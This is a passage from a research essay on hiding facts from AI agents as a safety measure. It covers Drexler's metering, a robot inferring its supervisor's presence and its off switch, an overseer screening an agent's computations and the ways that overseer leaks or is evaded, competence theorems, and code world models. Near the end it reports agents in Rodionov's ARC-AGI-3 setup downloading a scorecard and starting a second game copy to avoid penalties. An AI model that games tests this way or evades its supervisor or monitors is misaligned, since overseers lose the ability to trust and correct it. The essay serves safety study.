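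How well metering works depends on what the AI can infer. Drexler points out that no learner can guess a vocabulary, because without evidence it couldn't know whether the dictionary should be English, Chinese or Klingon. The same is true of most of biology, which depends on how life happened to evolve, and of the parts of chemistry that depend on quantities such as the mass of the electron. If developers leave out facts like these and control what the AI reads, it can't acquire them. A capable learner can, however, work out mathematics and logic for itself. Everyday knowledge of the world lies in between, and Drexler admits that how much an AI could infer from it "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

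Drexler's example of a specialist is an AI trained to design hypersonic aircraft, with language, politics and geophysics kept out of its lessons. But an aircraft designer needs to know how air density changes with altitude, which is a fact about the planet, and it could infer the size of the pilot from the dimensions of a cockpit. Drexler accepts that tasks can carry clues like these. He would restart each specialist from the same saved state before every task so that the clues can't build up. This also prevents the specialist from learning from experience, though he would let it consult a catalog of earlier designs.

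Narrow specialists solve only parts of problems, so Drexler would connect them. In his engineering system, one program talks with customers and knows their language. A second turns their wishes into a physical specification, and the programs that design and test the product receive only that specification. Connecting the specialists recovers much of the lost usefulness, but Drexler himself raises the most serious objection, that several harmless specialists might together have the broad abilities he set out to separate. He concedes that his techniques cannot ensure safety on their own.

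The original AI might also hide something in the small program. Drexler would guard against this by going back to a version of the AI saved before it could have had dangerous plans. That works only if AI becomes good at improving AI before it becomes dangerous, which he assumes but does not show.

### How easily an agent could work out what is missing

Drexler's distinction also applies to the other proposals. Arbitrary facts that leave no trace in the agent's data are the hardest to recover. No robot, however intelligent, can deduce a door's four-digit code without evidence about it. Metering could keep out much of this knowledge, but not knowledge that follows from general principles or from the task itself.

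Some facts about people, such as a supervisor's name and the arguments that persuade her, are arbitrary enough to be hard to guess. But a robot could infer from stairs and door handles that people exist and roughly how tall they are. The more closely its work serves people, the more it will be able to infer about them.

The self-unaware oracle is in a weaker position because its data may fully describe the machine it runs on. It lacks only the knowledge that it is that machine. It could infer this from a single match between its own calculations and a published answer, so the design depends on keeping every record of those calculations out of the world model.

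BoMAI is at the far end of the scale because its designers expect it to infer facts about the outside world. They rely on it having no motive to influence that world, so the inference does no harm if their assumptions hold.

The existence of a robot's off switch and its location fall at different points on this scale. The location is arbitrary, so designers may be able to withhold it. But a robot that knows some engineering could guess that cautious people would have fitted a switch somewhere. Hiding the location would not stop the robot from looking, so the designers would also have to remove its reason to look.

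## Why exclusion cannot guarantee ignorance: theoretical limits

Even if designers delete every mention of a fact from the model an agent plans with, the agent may still act on that fact. It may infer the fact from what they left in or from other things it knows. An agent that is very good at its job may need to hold the fact in some form. And if the model is hard to read, designers may be unable to find the fact in order to delete it.

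### Inference

Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor is in the building half the time. When she is in, the corridor lights are on with probability 0.8, her office door is open with probability 0.8, and a coat hangs on her hook with probability 0.8. When she is out, each of these has a probability of 0.2, because other people use the corridor, the office and the hook. Once we know whether she is in, one trace tells us nothing more about another. A robot that sees all three can calculate

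Pr(she is in | all three) = (0.5 × 0.8³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.256 ÷ 0.260 ≈ 0.985

So if the designers only stop the robot from seeing her directly, they have hidden very little.

They could also delete the variable for her presence by summing it out, as in forgetting. The model then contains only the lights, the door and the coat, with the right probability for every combination. But the coat's probability is 0.50 before the robot has looked at anything, and 0.76 after it has seen the lights on and the door open. The model still contains information about the supervisor, because her presence is the only reason the three traces are correlated.

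This information can change the robot's plans. Suppose the supervisor stops half of the robot's runs when she is in. A model that leaves her out predicts that the robot will finish 99% of its runs when it has seen none of the traces and 51% when it has seen all three. The planner can therefore raise its predicted completion rate by waiting until the lights go off, the door closes and the coat disappears, and the robot would then be avoiding her without having any concept of her.

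The designers could also cut the links between the traces, so that the model treats each one as a separate coin toss. That hides the supervisor but makes the predictions wrong. The model assigns a 12.5% probability to finding all three traces together, which happens 26% of the time. Given two of the traces, it predicts the third correctly only half the time, compared with 68% for the linked model. If the robot has to steer by the corridor lights and squeeze past the open door, these errors will make it fail some deliveries.

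A learning system may even recreate the deleted variable. Listing the probability of every combination of n yes-or-no traces takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, while describing them through one hidden cause takes 2n + 1. Both methods need seven numbers for three traces, but for ten traces the list needs 1,023 and the hidden cause only 21. A learner that favors compact explanations will therefore tend to create an unnamed variable that is on when the supervisor is in.

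Fairness researchers have the same problem when they try to keep a program from discriminating. Deleting sex or race from the data, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call "fairness through blindness" in *Fairness Through Awareness*, fails because other data reveal the deleted attribute, a problem known as redundant encoding. Dwork and colleagues argue that months of online activity very probably reveal a person's demographic group, even if nobody has noticed how. They cite an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, which deleting his own entry would not have hidden.

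Dwork and colleagues ask for a public measure of how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and require that the program's treatment of the two differ by no more than that. This remedy does not rely on ignorance. Designers could apply the same rule to the robot by setting the measured difference to zero between any two situations that differ only in whether the supervisor is there. The robot would then have to behave identically in both, whatever it knew. But somebody has to decide which situations count as the same, and Dwork and colleagues consider justifying such a measure one of the hardest parts of their approach.

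They also discuss statistical parity, under which each outcome goes to the same proportion of a protected group as of everyone else, so the outcome reveals nothing about who is in the group. But someone has to know who is in the group to check that parity holds. The robot's designers likewise need their own record of when the supervisor was present, because otherwise they can't tell which of the remaining variables reveal her presence.

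Parity for a group also doesn't extend to its subgroups. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who may not target HIV-positive people but mainly wants to reach those with AIDS. Suppose 100 people in a town are HIV-positive, 20 of them have AIDS, and the advertisement goes to a fifth of the town. The advertiser can show it to all 20 people with AIDS and to none of the other 80. Parity still holds, because a fifth of the HIV-positive group sees the advertisement. Similarly, a variable in the robot's model could reveal nothing about whether the supervisor is in the building and still reveal whether she is standing at the switch.

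Database designers study this kind of problem as inference control. A payroll system might refuse to reveal one person's salary but answer questions about totals. Anyone who asks for the total for ten people and then for nine of them can subtract to find the tenth salary. A common defense is differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues show to be a special case of their fairness rule. It randomizes the answers so that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one record but e^5, or about 148, for fifty, so the protection is weak for anything that affects many records at once. One person's salary hardly changes a payroll total, but a supervisor affects much of what a robot sees all day, so enough noise to hide her would also make the robot's model of the corridor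 useless.

An agent can't infer a fact that leaves no trace, such as the door code. If a fact does leave traces but the task doesn't depend on them, designers can prevent the inference with little loss of performance. For example, they could remove the lights, the door and the coat from the model of a robot that navigates by floor markings. The robot could then no longer infer the supervisor's presence from them, but it could still deliver parcels.

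### Computation

An agent that reasons well may not need traces of a fact to infer it. If the robot knows that the supervisor works every third day and that she worked on the first of the month, it can count forward to work out that she will be in on the nineteenth. To keep a fact like this from the robot, the designers would have to limit what it can infer as well as what it is told.

One way to try to keep an agent ignorant of something is to screen its computations. Suppose an agent is looking for a cancer cure, and a person will approve or reject its plan. The designers want it to think hard about medicine but not about the person, because an agent that could predict the person could search for a useless plan that wins approval. They add an overseer, a second program that predicts at least as well as the agent. Before each computation, the overseer estimates how much better it could predict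 the person if it had the result. If the improvement is too large, it blocks the computation. Otherwise the computation runs, and its result goes into a store that both programs can read.

The argument for safety breaks down in several places. Its premise is that the overseer predicts at least as well as the agent, so if the agent could use the store to predict the person, the overseer could too. The overseer has kept its own uncertainty about the person high, and the conclusion is that the agent must be uncertain too.

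The scheme works only if uncertainty can be measured, usually as entropy in bits. The robot's uncertainty about whether its supervisor is in starts at one bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss. If it finds all three traces, this falls by 0.28 bits with the first, 0.40 with the second and 0.21 with the third. An overseer that allowed half a bit per result would approve all three and leave the robot 98.5% sure, so the limit has to apply to the running total.

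Even a limit on the total can miss a leak. Suppose the person is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" to the agent's plan, and gives one of eight equally likely reasons with a "no". The entropy of the answer and reason together is 2.5 bits. If the agent then learns that the person will say "no", the entropy rises to 3 bits, because all eight reasons remain possible. The overseer would see more uncertainty about the person, although the agent now knows the decision.

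Refusals also reveal information. If the robot asks to analyze the lighting records of eight rooms and the overseer refuses only one, the robot learns which room has something to do with the supervisor.

Results that were harmless when the overseer approved them can become informative later. As the store grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and with more time it can draw more conclusions from old results. For example, a program may infer nothing about two large prime numbers from their product in one second, but find both in a week. By then the agent has already read the product, so the overseer can no longer withhold it.

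The overseer can also know too much. If it can already predict the person perfectly, no result will improve its predictions, so it will approve everything. It must therefore predict at least as well as the agent while remaining ignorant of the one subject it guards.

The most serious flaw is that useful work can't be separated from the forbidden subject. Finding a cure that a person would accept requires learning something about what that person accepts, so Shah's objection applies that useful behavior always contains information about human wishes. General-purpose tools cause the same problem, since a faster way of inverting matrices helps with predicting people as well as with chemistry. An overseer strict enough to block all such information would block most of the work.

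The scheme also assumes that the danger comes from thinking hard about people. With enough records of human behavior, a simple learning program could find out what sways people without running anything like a model of a person. An approved computation might be an intelligent program that looks for results the overseer will misjudge. An agent can also do great harm without predicting anyone's behavior. For example, a robot could flood a building without knowing who is inside.

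These limits matter little for an agent with a small, fixed planner. If the robot only searches a table of corridors and journey times, its designers can work out everything it could conclude. An agent also can't deduce a fact that its information doesn't determine. In practice, it can't deduce one that would take too long to calculate either, which is the principle behind encryption.

### Competence

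A more general limit follows from the theorem of Richens and colleagues that a capable agent's choices reveal an approximate world model. Their error bound implies that competence forces an agent to know about common events long before rare ones. Suppose an agent's success rate falls short of the best possible by at most one tenth. If an event happens half the time, goals of four steps are enough to guarantee that the error in its recovered probability is smaller than the probability itself. If the event happens once in a thousand tries, the agent has to handle goals of more than 2,200 steps for the same guarantee.

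The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, that the agent has at least two actions, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes worlds with permanent accidents, such as a robot falling down the stairs and never being able to get up. The agent must also do reasonably well at every goal in the set. Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't meet this requirement, in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agents handled well. The world was small and artificial, but the result suggests that the requirement is stricter than necessary.

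Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that a good average is enough. The proof also covers agents that act partly at random and agents that see only part of their world. It treats predictions as bets on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the likelier outcome has probability ½ + m and the agent backs the wrong side with probability w, then

shortfall = w × 4m ÷ (1 + 2m)

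In the supervisor example, a robot that has seen the lights on and the door open should bet that the coat is there, because the probability is 0.76. Here m is 0.26, and the shortfall is about 0.69 × w. If the robot's shortfall on bets like this averages 5%, it bets on the wrong side at most 7% of the time. An agent without the information can't do well by acting at random, because every wrong bet lowers its score.

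Nayebi's result about memory is the most relevant to exclusion. Suppose the robot is facing a blank wall, having just seen either the lights on and the door open, or the lights off and the door closed. It should bet on the coat in the first case and against it in the second. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two pasts, it has to bet the same way in both, and its shortfall averages at least 0.69 ÷ 2, or about 35%. Removing the supervisor from a robot's memory means merging pasts like these, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the resulting loss in performance.

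Not knowing a fact hurts an agent's performance more if the fact matters to several tasks. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Nayebi gives the example of an animal that has seen a predator. Even after the predator is out of sight, the animal should change both where it looks for food and how it goes home, so it needs a lasting internal estimate of danger. An agent that does well across such a mixture of tasks must keep track of hidden conditions that change the best decision. If the supervisor can interrupt the robot's deliveries, cleaning and battery charging, her presence is such a condition.

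Under some further assumptions, Nayebi also proved that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and keep no more information than they need, their memory states match one to one. Suppose designers delete the supervisor from one robot's world model but leave her in another's, and both robots then do equally well on bets that depend on her. The first robot must still make the same distinctions as the second, under different names. Nayebi notes that the translation between the two could be arbitrarily complicated, so the designers might never find her in the first robot's memory.

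These theorems offer a way of checking whether exclusion has worked. If the designers have cut the links between the traces and the robot still guesses the coat correctly 68% of the time, it evidently still has the links somewhere. To find out how confident it is, they need more than simple bets, because an agent that always backs the likelier side bets the same way at 0.6 as at 0.9. Nayebi's solution is to offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and to see at what odds the agent switches. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of δ, the mean squared error is at most

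2δ + 1 ÷ (4K²)

With ten lotteries and a shortfall of 1%, the typical error is at most 0.15. A poor result in such a test is harder to interpret because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Its choices would then reflect less than it knows.

The method also recovers only what the agent expects to observe, since different hidden worlds can produce the same observations. Cifuentes avoids this limit by defining goals over hidden states. In the proof, the agent's best policy is to choose a bet and then wander at random until the outcome is settled, which works because nothing penalizes delay. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents scored less for taking longer, as a delivery robot normally would.

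If exclusion works, the agent gets worse at every goal that depends on the missing fact. The designers want this for goals such as avoiding the supervisor, but the robot will also be worse at finding her when she has to sign for a parcel. If the agent doesn't get worse, it has the fact somewhere outside the edited model. For example, it may have learned to turn left whenever the corridor lights are on, and that habit would survive in its policy. Language-model agents have many places outside the edited model where a fact could remain. Upreti and colleagues would like to separate seven kinds of knowledge, but they point out that these overlap. An agent's model of its task depends partly on its model of other agents, so deleting the supervisor from one could leave her in the other.

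Richens and colleagues proved that the limit does not apply to an agent with only one-step goals. Nayebi gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room warm by comparing two temperatures, without predicting anything.

Narrow agents need to model less of the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent competent at a limited set of intended outcomes must encode a partial world model, covering the actions that serve those outcomes. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, in a world with n states and m actions, the best policy for an agent with a single reward carries n × log₂ m bits of information about the world. A robot that chooses among four directions at each of 100 locations would carry 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of plain text. This figure doesn't depend on how the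 agent stores the information, and it doesn't specify which facts the information is about.

Even a very capable agent can lack some causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can do well at every goal in a fixed world without knowing which of two simultaneous things causes the other. The robot could master its building without knowing whether the supervisor turns on the lights or comes in because they are on. It would need to know that only if something changed, such as someone putting the lights on a timer.

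### Readability

Designers have to find a fact in a model before they can remove it. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) examines how far designers can shrink a world model without changing anything the agent could notice. The paper focuses on simulated worlds for testing AI systems before release, but its mathematics applies to any model that turns actions into observations.

Shrinking a model can make it easier to read. Suppose a robot deals cards from a shuffled pack and has a camera that distinguishes only red from black. A full model must cover about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. To predict the colors, the robot only has to count the red and black cards it has dealt, which gives at most 27 × 27 = 729 combinations. The smaller model omits nothing the robot could detect, and it is easy to understand.

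But the smallest possible model may be unreadable. The usual way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave alike. Rosas and colleagues show that this can leave the model larger than necessary, because a set of states may be redundant in combination even though no two of them are alike. A mathematical procedure can remove this redundancy, but the resulting model may use quasi-probabilities, which can be negative though they still add up to 1.

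For example, suppose a three-sided coin has sides with quasi-probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and −0.1. Someone who can't tell the last two sides apart sees an ordinary fair coin, so the predictions are correct. But a coin can't land on a side −10% of the time, and no simulator could produce such tosses. Rosas and colleagues conclude that models like this are the most compact but largely uninterpretable. Their proof shows that efficiency and readability can conflict, but it doesn't explain why today's neural networks are hard to read, since their states are opaque for other reasons.

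The conflict is milder for predictive models, whose states contain only information from the agent's past. Merging equivalent states in any of these models leads to the same smallest predictive model, the ε-transducer. Two histories share a state if they give the same predictions for everything the agent might do next. The ε-transducer may have more states than a model with quasi-probabilities, but it uses ordinary probabilities, and each state summarizes what the agent has seen and done.

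Even this model can undo an exclusion. Suppose the robot keeps checking for further traces like the lights, the door and the coat. Its predictions then depend on a single number d, the traces it has found minus the traces it has looked for and not found. The smallest predictive model is just this running score. But d also determines the probability that the supervisor is in, which is

4^d ÷ (4^d + 1)

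or 0.8 when d is 1, 0.94 when it is 2 and 0.985 when it is 3. If the designers delete the supervisor and then compress the model as far as possible, she comes back as its only variable. They can read the score easily enough, but they still have to realize what it measures.

The best form for a model also depends on what people want to learn from it. Ideally, they would trace a bad outcome to its causes by running the model backwards. Rosas and colleagues show that some models no longer describe the same world when run backwards, so a model that is good for prediction may be poor for an investigation.

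Learned models are harder to read than any of these examples. Holtman notes that when an agent sees its world only through sensors, designers can require its planning model to predict the right sensor readings, but this doesn't constrain the rest of the model, which may be "almost a black box". Designers would then have to define the reward through the predicted sensor readings too, which restores the agent's incentive to tamper with its sensors.

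Readability requires few extra resources when the task is small. The corridor table is readable and small, and a delivery robot that works in one building could probably use a map with thousands of labeled entries, even if a more compact model existed. A general-purpose assistant would need a vastly larger model, so it would be harder to give up the resources an unreadable one would save. Such an assistant is also the most likely to retain a missing fact somewhere else, because it is broadly competent.

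## Experiments with readable models: how well they plan and where they fail

Early AI researchers wrote world models by hand, and few of these grew beyond toy scenes like SHRDLU's blocks. Language models can now write them, in a planning language or as ordinary programs, and a conventional search program uses them to plan. Researchers have tested such agents on household chores, board games, Atari games and puzzles that come without instructions. The agents often plan well, but their models can pass every test and still be wrong about something the planner depends on.

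### Planning languages

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and its effects. To put a block on a table, for example, a robot must be holding the block. Afterwards, its hand is empty and the block is on the table. Using these descriptions, a planner can search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal.

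Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write PDDL models for a household robot and two standard planning problems. GPT-4 took one action at a time and wrote its preconditions and effects from a short description. It reused terms from a growing list and added new ones, such as "the appliance is on", as needed. The researchers then repeated the process with the finished list, because GPT-4 could miss a precondition the first time. For example, until it had written the action for opening furniture, it might overlook that some furniture has to be open before the robot can use it.

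The PDDL models covered 41 actions, with more than 400 conditions and effects, and they contained mistakes. A syntax checker found the formal errors. GPT-4 translated the models into English so that a person could point out factual errors, which GPT-4 then corrected. With the corrected models, a conventional planner solved 48 tasks. The researchers also had a language model do the planning and used the PDDL models only to check its plans. The checks helped, but the language model's weak planning still limited the results.

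People who work this way correct the model once instead of correcting every plan. However, they are reading GPT-4's translation of the model, and an error in the translation could hide a wrong entry.

### Programs that contain the rules of a game

An ordinary program can represent more than a basic planning language can, including chance and hidden information. *Agent2World* (2025) treats both programs and planning-language models as executable descriptions of an environment's states, actions and transitions. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions a program needs to model a game, which return the legal moves, the position after a move, whose turn it is, what each player can see, and the payoffs at the end. If the program is correct, a search method can use it to play the game without training.

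Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested this at Google DeepMind on ten games, including four they invented so that the games could not be in any language model's training data. For each game, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and records of five matches, and it wrote the world model as a Python program. Each recorded move served as a test, and when the program failed one, Gemini received the error message and tried to fix the program. The researchers kept many versions and mostly returned to those that passed the most tests or had been repaired the fewest times. A tree search then used the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

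In the five games without hidden information, Gemini wrote a correct program every time. Search using these programs played about as well as the same search using the true rules, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, so the similar performance to search with the true rules is the more lasting result.

In games such as poker, the agent also needs a belief about the cards it can't see. Gemini wrote a second function that proposes a possible history of the game, including the hidden deals. The tests checked that this history would have produced what the player saw, but not that the function gave it the right probability. Lehrach and colleagues argue that knowing which deals are possible is already very informative in card games, because the evidence rules out most deals. That seems right for cards, but a delivery robot can rarely rule out a blocked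 corridor, and its choice depends on whether the probability of a blockage is 0.3 or 0.6.

The method failed on Gin rummy, which has an elaborate scoring phase. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program predicted 75% of test transitions correctly, and the histories it proposed fitted the evidence 54% of the time. The agent still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to Gemini playing very weakly and often forfeiting. Across all ten games, the agent did worse than Gemini only in Hand of war, an invented card game.

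In another experiment, the training records left out the hidden cards and showed only what the agent could see as a player. The programs got worse, and in a bargaining game the share of proposed histories that fitted new evidence fell from 100% to 67%. The agents still played almost as well as before, so a belief function can be faulty without lowering the score much.

### Learning the rules from play

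WorldCoder (2024) has a language model write a world model as a single Python program, based on an agent's experience, and repair the program when it doesn't match what happened. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PoE-World* that one large program is too hard to find for anything as complicated as an Atari game, so they have the language model write hundreds of small ones, each covering a single regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies".

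Each small program gives a probability to every possible value of some feature, such as an object's speed. PoE-World multiplies these together, after raising each to the power of a learned weight θ:

P(next value) ∝ P₁(next value)^θ₁ × P₂(next value)^θ₂ × …

Suppose one program predicts with probability 0.9 that a robot will keep moving because its motor is on, and another predicts with probability 0.9 that it will stop because there is a wall ahead. If their weights are 1 and 2 respectively, "moving" gets 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and "stopped" gets 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. After normalization, the combined model predicts a stop with probability 0.9. Useless programs get low weights, and the system deletes them.

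PoE-World was given less than a minute of recorded play from each of two games, and its agent could practise for at most 3,000 steps. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb ladders and avoid skulls to reach a key. PoE-World's agent got the key, but WorldCoder didn't, and neither did a standard model-free neural network after 20 million steps. In *Pong*, where the first side to 21 wins, PoE-World lost by 12 points on average and WorldCoder by 17. The neural network lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. So the programs helped most when experience was scarce.

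PoE-World relies on separate software to turn each frame into a list of objects. The researchers had to adapt that software by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. PoE-World's model for *Montezuma's Revenge* is also long, at more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's has fewer than 100 and is much easier to read, but it lets the player fly and fire bullets, which the real game doesn't allow.

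### One agent from first observation to action

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the buttons do and what counts as winning. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built an agent for these games around Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Rodionov's agent learns each game by writing a program that simulates it.

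Suppose a game shows a blue square, some grey cells and a green cell. The agent presses "right", the square moves one cell, and the agent writes this as a rule in its Python model. It then runs a verifier that replays every recorded action through the model and compares the predicted pictures with the recorded ones. If the square once stayed put beside a grey cell, the predicted picture for that step will be wrong. The agent then has to find out why, and might add a rule that grey cells block movement.

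Next, a simple control program prompts the agent to simplify the model, for example by merging separate rules for "left" and "right" into one rule about movement. Many programs can fit a short record, and a simpler one is more likely to still work on the next level. The agent then searches the model for a route to the green cell. It can try thousands of routes in the model, whereas every real move counts against its score. Finally, another program carries out the chosen route one action at a time and stops as soon as the real picture differs from the predicted one. The mismatch goes into the record, and the agent returns to repairing the model.

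The official score rises with the number of levels completed and falls if the agent needs more actions than people do on their first attempt. The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and 41% with GPT-5.4. Results varied a lot between runs, and on one game GPT-5.4 scored 100% while GPT-5.5 scored 58%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong world model too early and keeps refining it instead of considering another.

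The verifier would undo exclusion if engineers applied it to the model the agent plans with. Suppose the record includes a time when somebody pressed a stop button and everything froze. A model without the button can't reproduce that record, so the agent would treat the mismatch as a mistake and add the button back. Holtman's separation of the two models avoids this, as long as the verifier checks only the learned model and the designers then delete the button from the copy used for planning.

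Early versions of Rodionov's test setup also let the agents learn about a game without modelling it. One agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material for the game from the internet. Another appears to have started a second copy of its game, where it could try moves without penalty. Someone who read only the agents' world models might not have noticed either case. Rodionov closed these routes and discarded the results, and notes that simpler agents with fewer constraints were more likely to use them.

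### Does the program help?

In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared four versions of the agent. The first only had to keep a prose description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth had to test it against the record as well. All four could write and run code at any time. The table gives the average score over the 25 public games. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how long the language model reasons.

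| Language model | Prose only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.3 | not run | not run | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | not run | not run | 98.8 |

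The agent with the tested program did best every time, though sometimes by very little, and each version played each game only once. Merely having to maintain a program made the agent worse in three of the four settings where Rodionov tried it. Using a better language model made more difference than changing the version of the agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest setting, the agent that kept only prose notes completed all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than people needed, and used about a third of the computing resources of the agent with the tested program. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data may include some of them.

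These results suggest that performance alone may not push developers towards readable models. With the best language model at its highest setting, the tested program had an advantage of 2.8 points, at more than three times the cost. Prose notes are also readable, but the language model chooses the agent's moves and need not follow the notes. Even the agents with a program could act without consulting it, so a reader could see what such an agent had written down about the game but not whether it had used it.

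Testing didn't prevent the agent from getting stuck on a wrong idea, either. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the version with the tested program scored under 5 on one game, while the prose version scored 91. In a run that Rodionov excluded for technical reasons, an agent with a tested program took 1,008 actions on a first level that takes people 61. In a later version, the agent is prompted after repeated failures to consider what it might be missing and what it will do differently. This version scored 82 with GPT-5.5, up from 74.8, but it also had a faster connection to the game, so the prompt may not account for the whole improvement.

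### Models made of objects and physical quantities

Programs need pictures to be turned into objects first. *AXIOM* (2025) presents a system that learns to do this itself, using statistics instead of code. It groups the pixels of each frame into objects with a position, a colour and a shape. It then sorts the objects into types, so that whatever it learns about one ball applies to all balls. All objects share a set of simple motion patterns, such as falling or bouncing, each described by a linear equation. A final component predicts which pattern an object will follow next from its type, the nearest other object and the agent's action. When no existing pattern explains what happened, the system adds a new one, and it regularly merges redundant patterns.

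AXIOM learned ten games in 10,000 steps each and outscored popular deep-learning methods given the same amount of practice. Its developers designed the games to test it, using plain single-coloured shapes, and say they haven't tested it on the complicated control tasks common in the field. They call the model interpretable. An object's position is easy to read, but a motion pattern is a set of coefficients that somebody can label "ball in free flight" only after watching what it does.

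For robots and cars, the natural variables are physical ones such as position and speed. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, explain why these are hard to find in an ordinary latent model. Neural networks tend to spread each feature over many internal numbers, so no single number is the speed. One of their remedies is to train the network so that a change in the picture produces the matching change in the variables:

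enc(f(x)) = g(enc(x))

Here x is the picture, enc is the network that turns it into variables, f is a change to the picture, and g is the corresponding change to the variables. If f moves a parcel one metre further along the corridor, g should add one metre to the parcel's position and change nothing else. If f only dims the lights, g should leave the variables unchanged.

Peper and colleagues tested their principles on two benchmarks, in what they call lightweight validation. They found no existing design in which both the state and the rules of change are fully readable, and their own proposal for a self-driving car isn't fully readable either. It has one set of variables for the physics of the car and its surroundings, a second for interactions with other road users, and a third for anything else relevant. They would leave the third set as an ordinary opaque representation, so it could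 still contain facts that designers had removed from the first two.

### The strongest latent models

Dreamer is a long-running series of agents that learn by practising inside a latent model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which plays Minecraft. Its latent model can be trained mostly on video with no record of which keys the player pressed. The policy first learns to imitate recorded players, then improves by reinforcement learning on sequences the model generates.

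Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 also did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from 100 times as much data. No readable model described here comes close to handling a task that long from raw video.

Readable and latent models currently have different strengths. When a world consists of discrete pieces that follow rules someone can state, a language model can write a program that lets a conventional search play as well as it would with the true rules. Programs also beat neural networks at some Atari games when they have little experience to learn from and a reliable list of objects. Latent models are well ahead when the input is raw video. None of these studies tested both kinds on the same long, visually complicated task, so the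 size of the gap is unknown.

Latent models make strange mistakes. Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention one that had trained on almost 100 hours of play and still predicted that the player could walk through a wall. WorldCoder's program made a similar mistake when it let the player fly. Unlike the latent model, the program is readable, so someone can open it and see that it lacks a rule about ladders and platforms.

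### Reading latent models, and whether people can read any of them

New tools make latent models somewhat less opaque. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldModelLens, which offers the same set of tests for many designs, including the Dreamer family. Researchers had been rewriting these tests for every new model. The tool lets them train probes, record a model's internal numbers over time, and replay a recorded episode with one number changed to see how the predicted future changes.

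One of the tests, activation patching, finds out which internal numbers matter for a prediction. The researcher runs the model on a normal input and on a damaged one, then repeats the damaged run with one set of numbers copied over from the normal run. The result is the share of the lost performance that the copy restores:

recovery = (patched − damaged) ÷ (normal − damaged)

Suppose a model predicts a blocked corridor with probability 0.9 from a clear picture and 0.3 from a blurred one. If copying one set of numbers from the clear run into the blurred run raises the prediction to 0.75, that restores 0.45 of the 0.6 difference, a recovery of 75%. Those numbers evidently carry much of the information about the blockage. Other numbers may carry it too, so a high recovery score doesn't prove that deleting this set would remove the information.

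The tool slows a model by about 12% even when it isn't being used, which is small enough to leave it in place during training. But Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the full set of tests on only one model, I-JEPA, which predicts features of images and takes no actions. We don't yet know whether the tests reveal much about what a Dreamer agent predicts about the world.

There is little evidence about how well people can read these models. *One Life to Learn* (2025), which describes a system that learns such models through unguided exploration, calls world models written as code interpretable and editable. Most researchers in the field seem to take this for granted, and they measure scores, accuracy and cost instead. The closest to a test of reading is work by Guan and colleagues, in which people used a translation to find factual errors in a model of 41 actions. For now, "readable"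 means only that a person could read the model, which would be hard with a program as long as PoE-World's 4,000 lines. A useful experiment would give people a program of that size with one rule missing or wrong, and count how many of them found the error.

### Why planners find a model's mistakes

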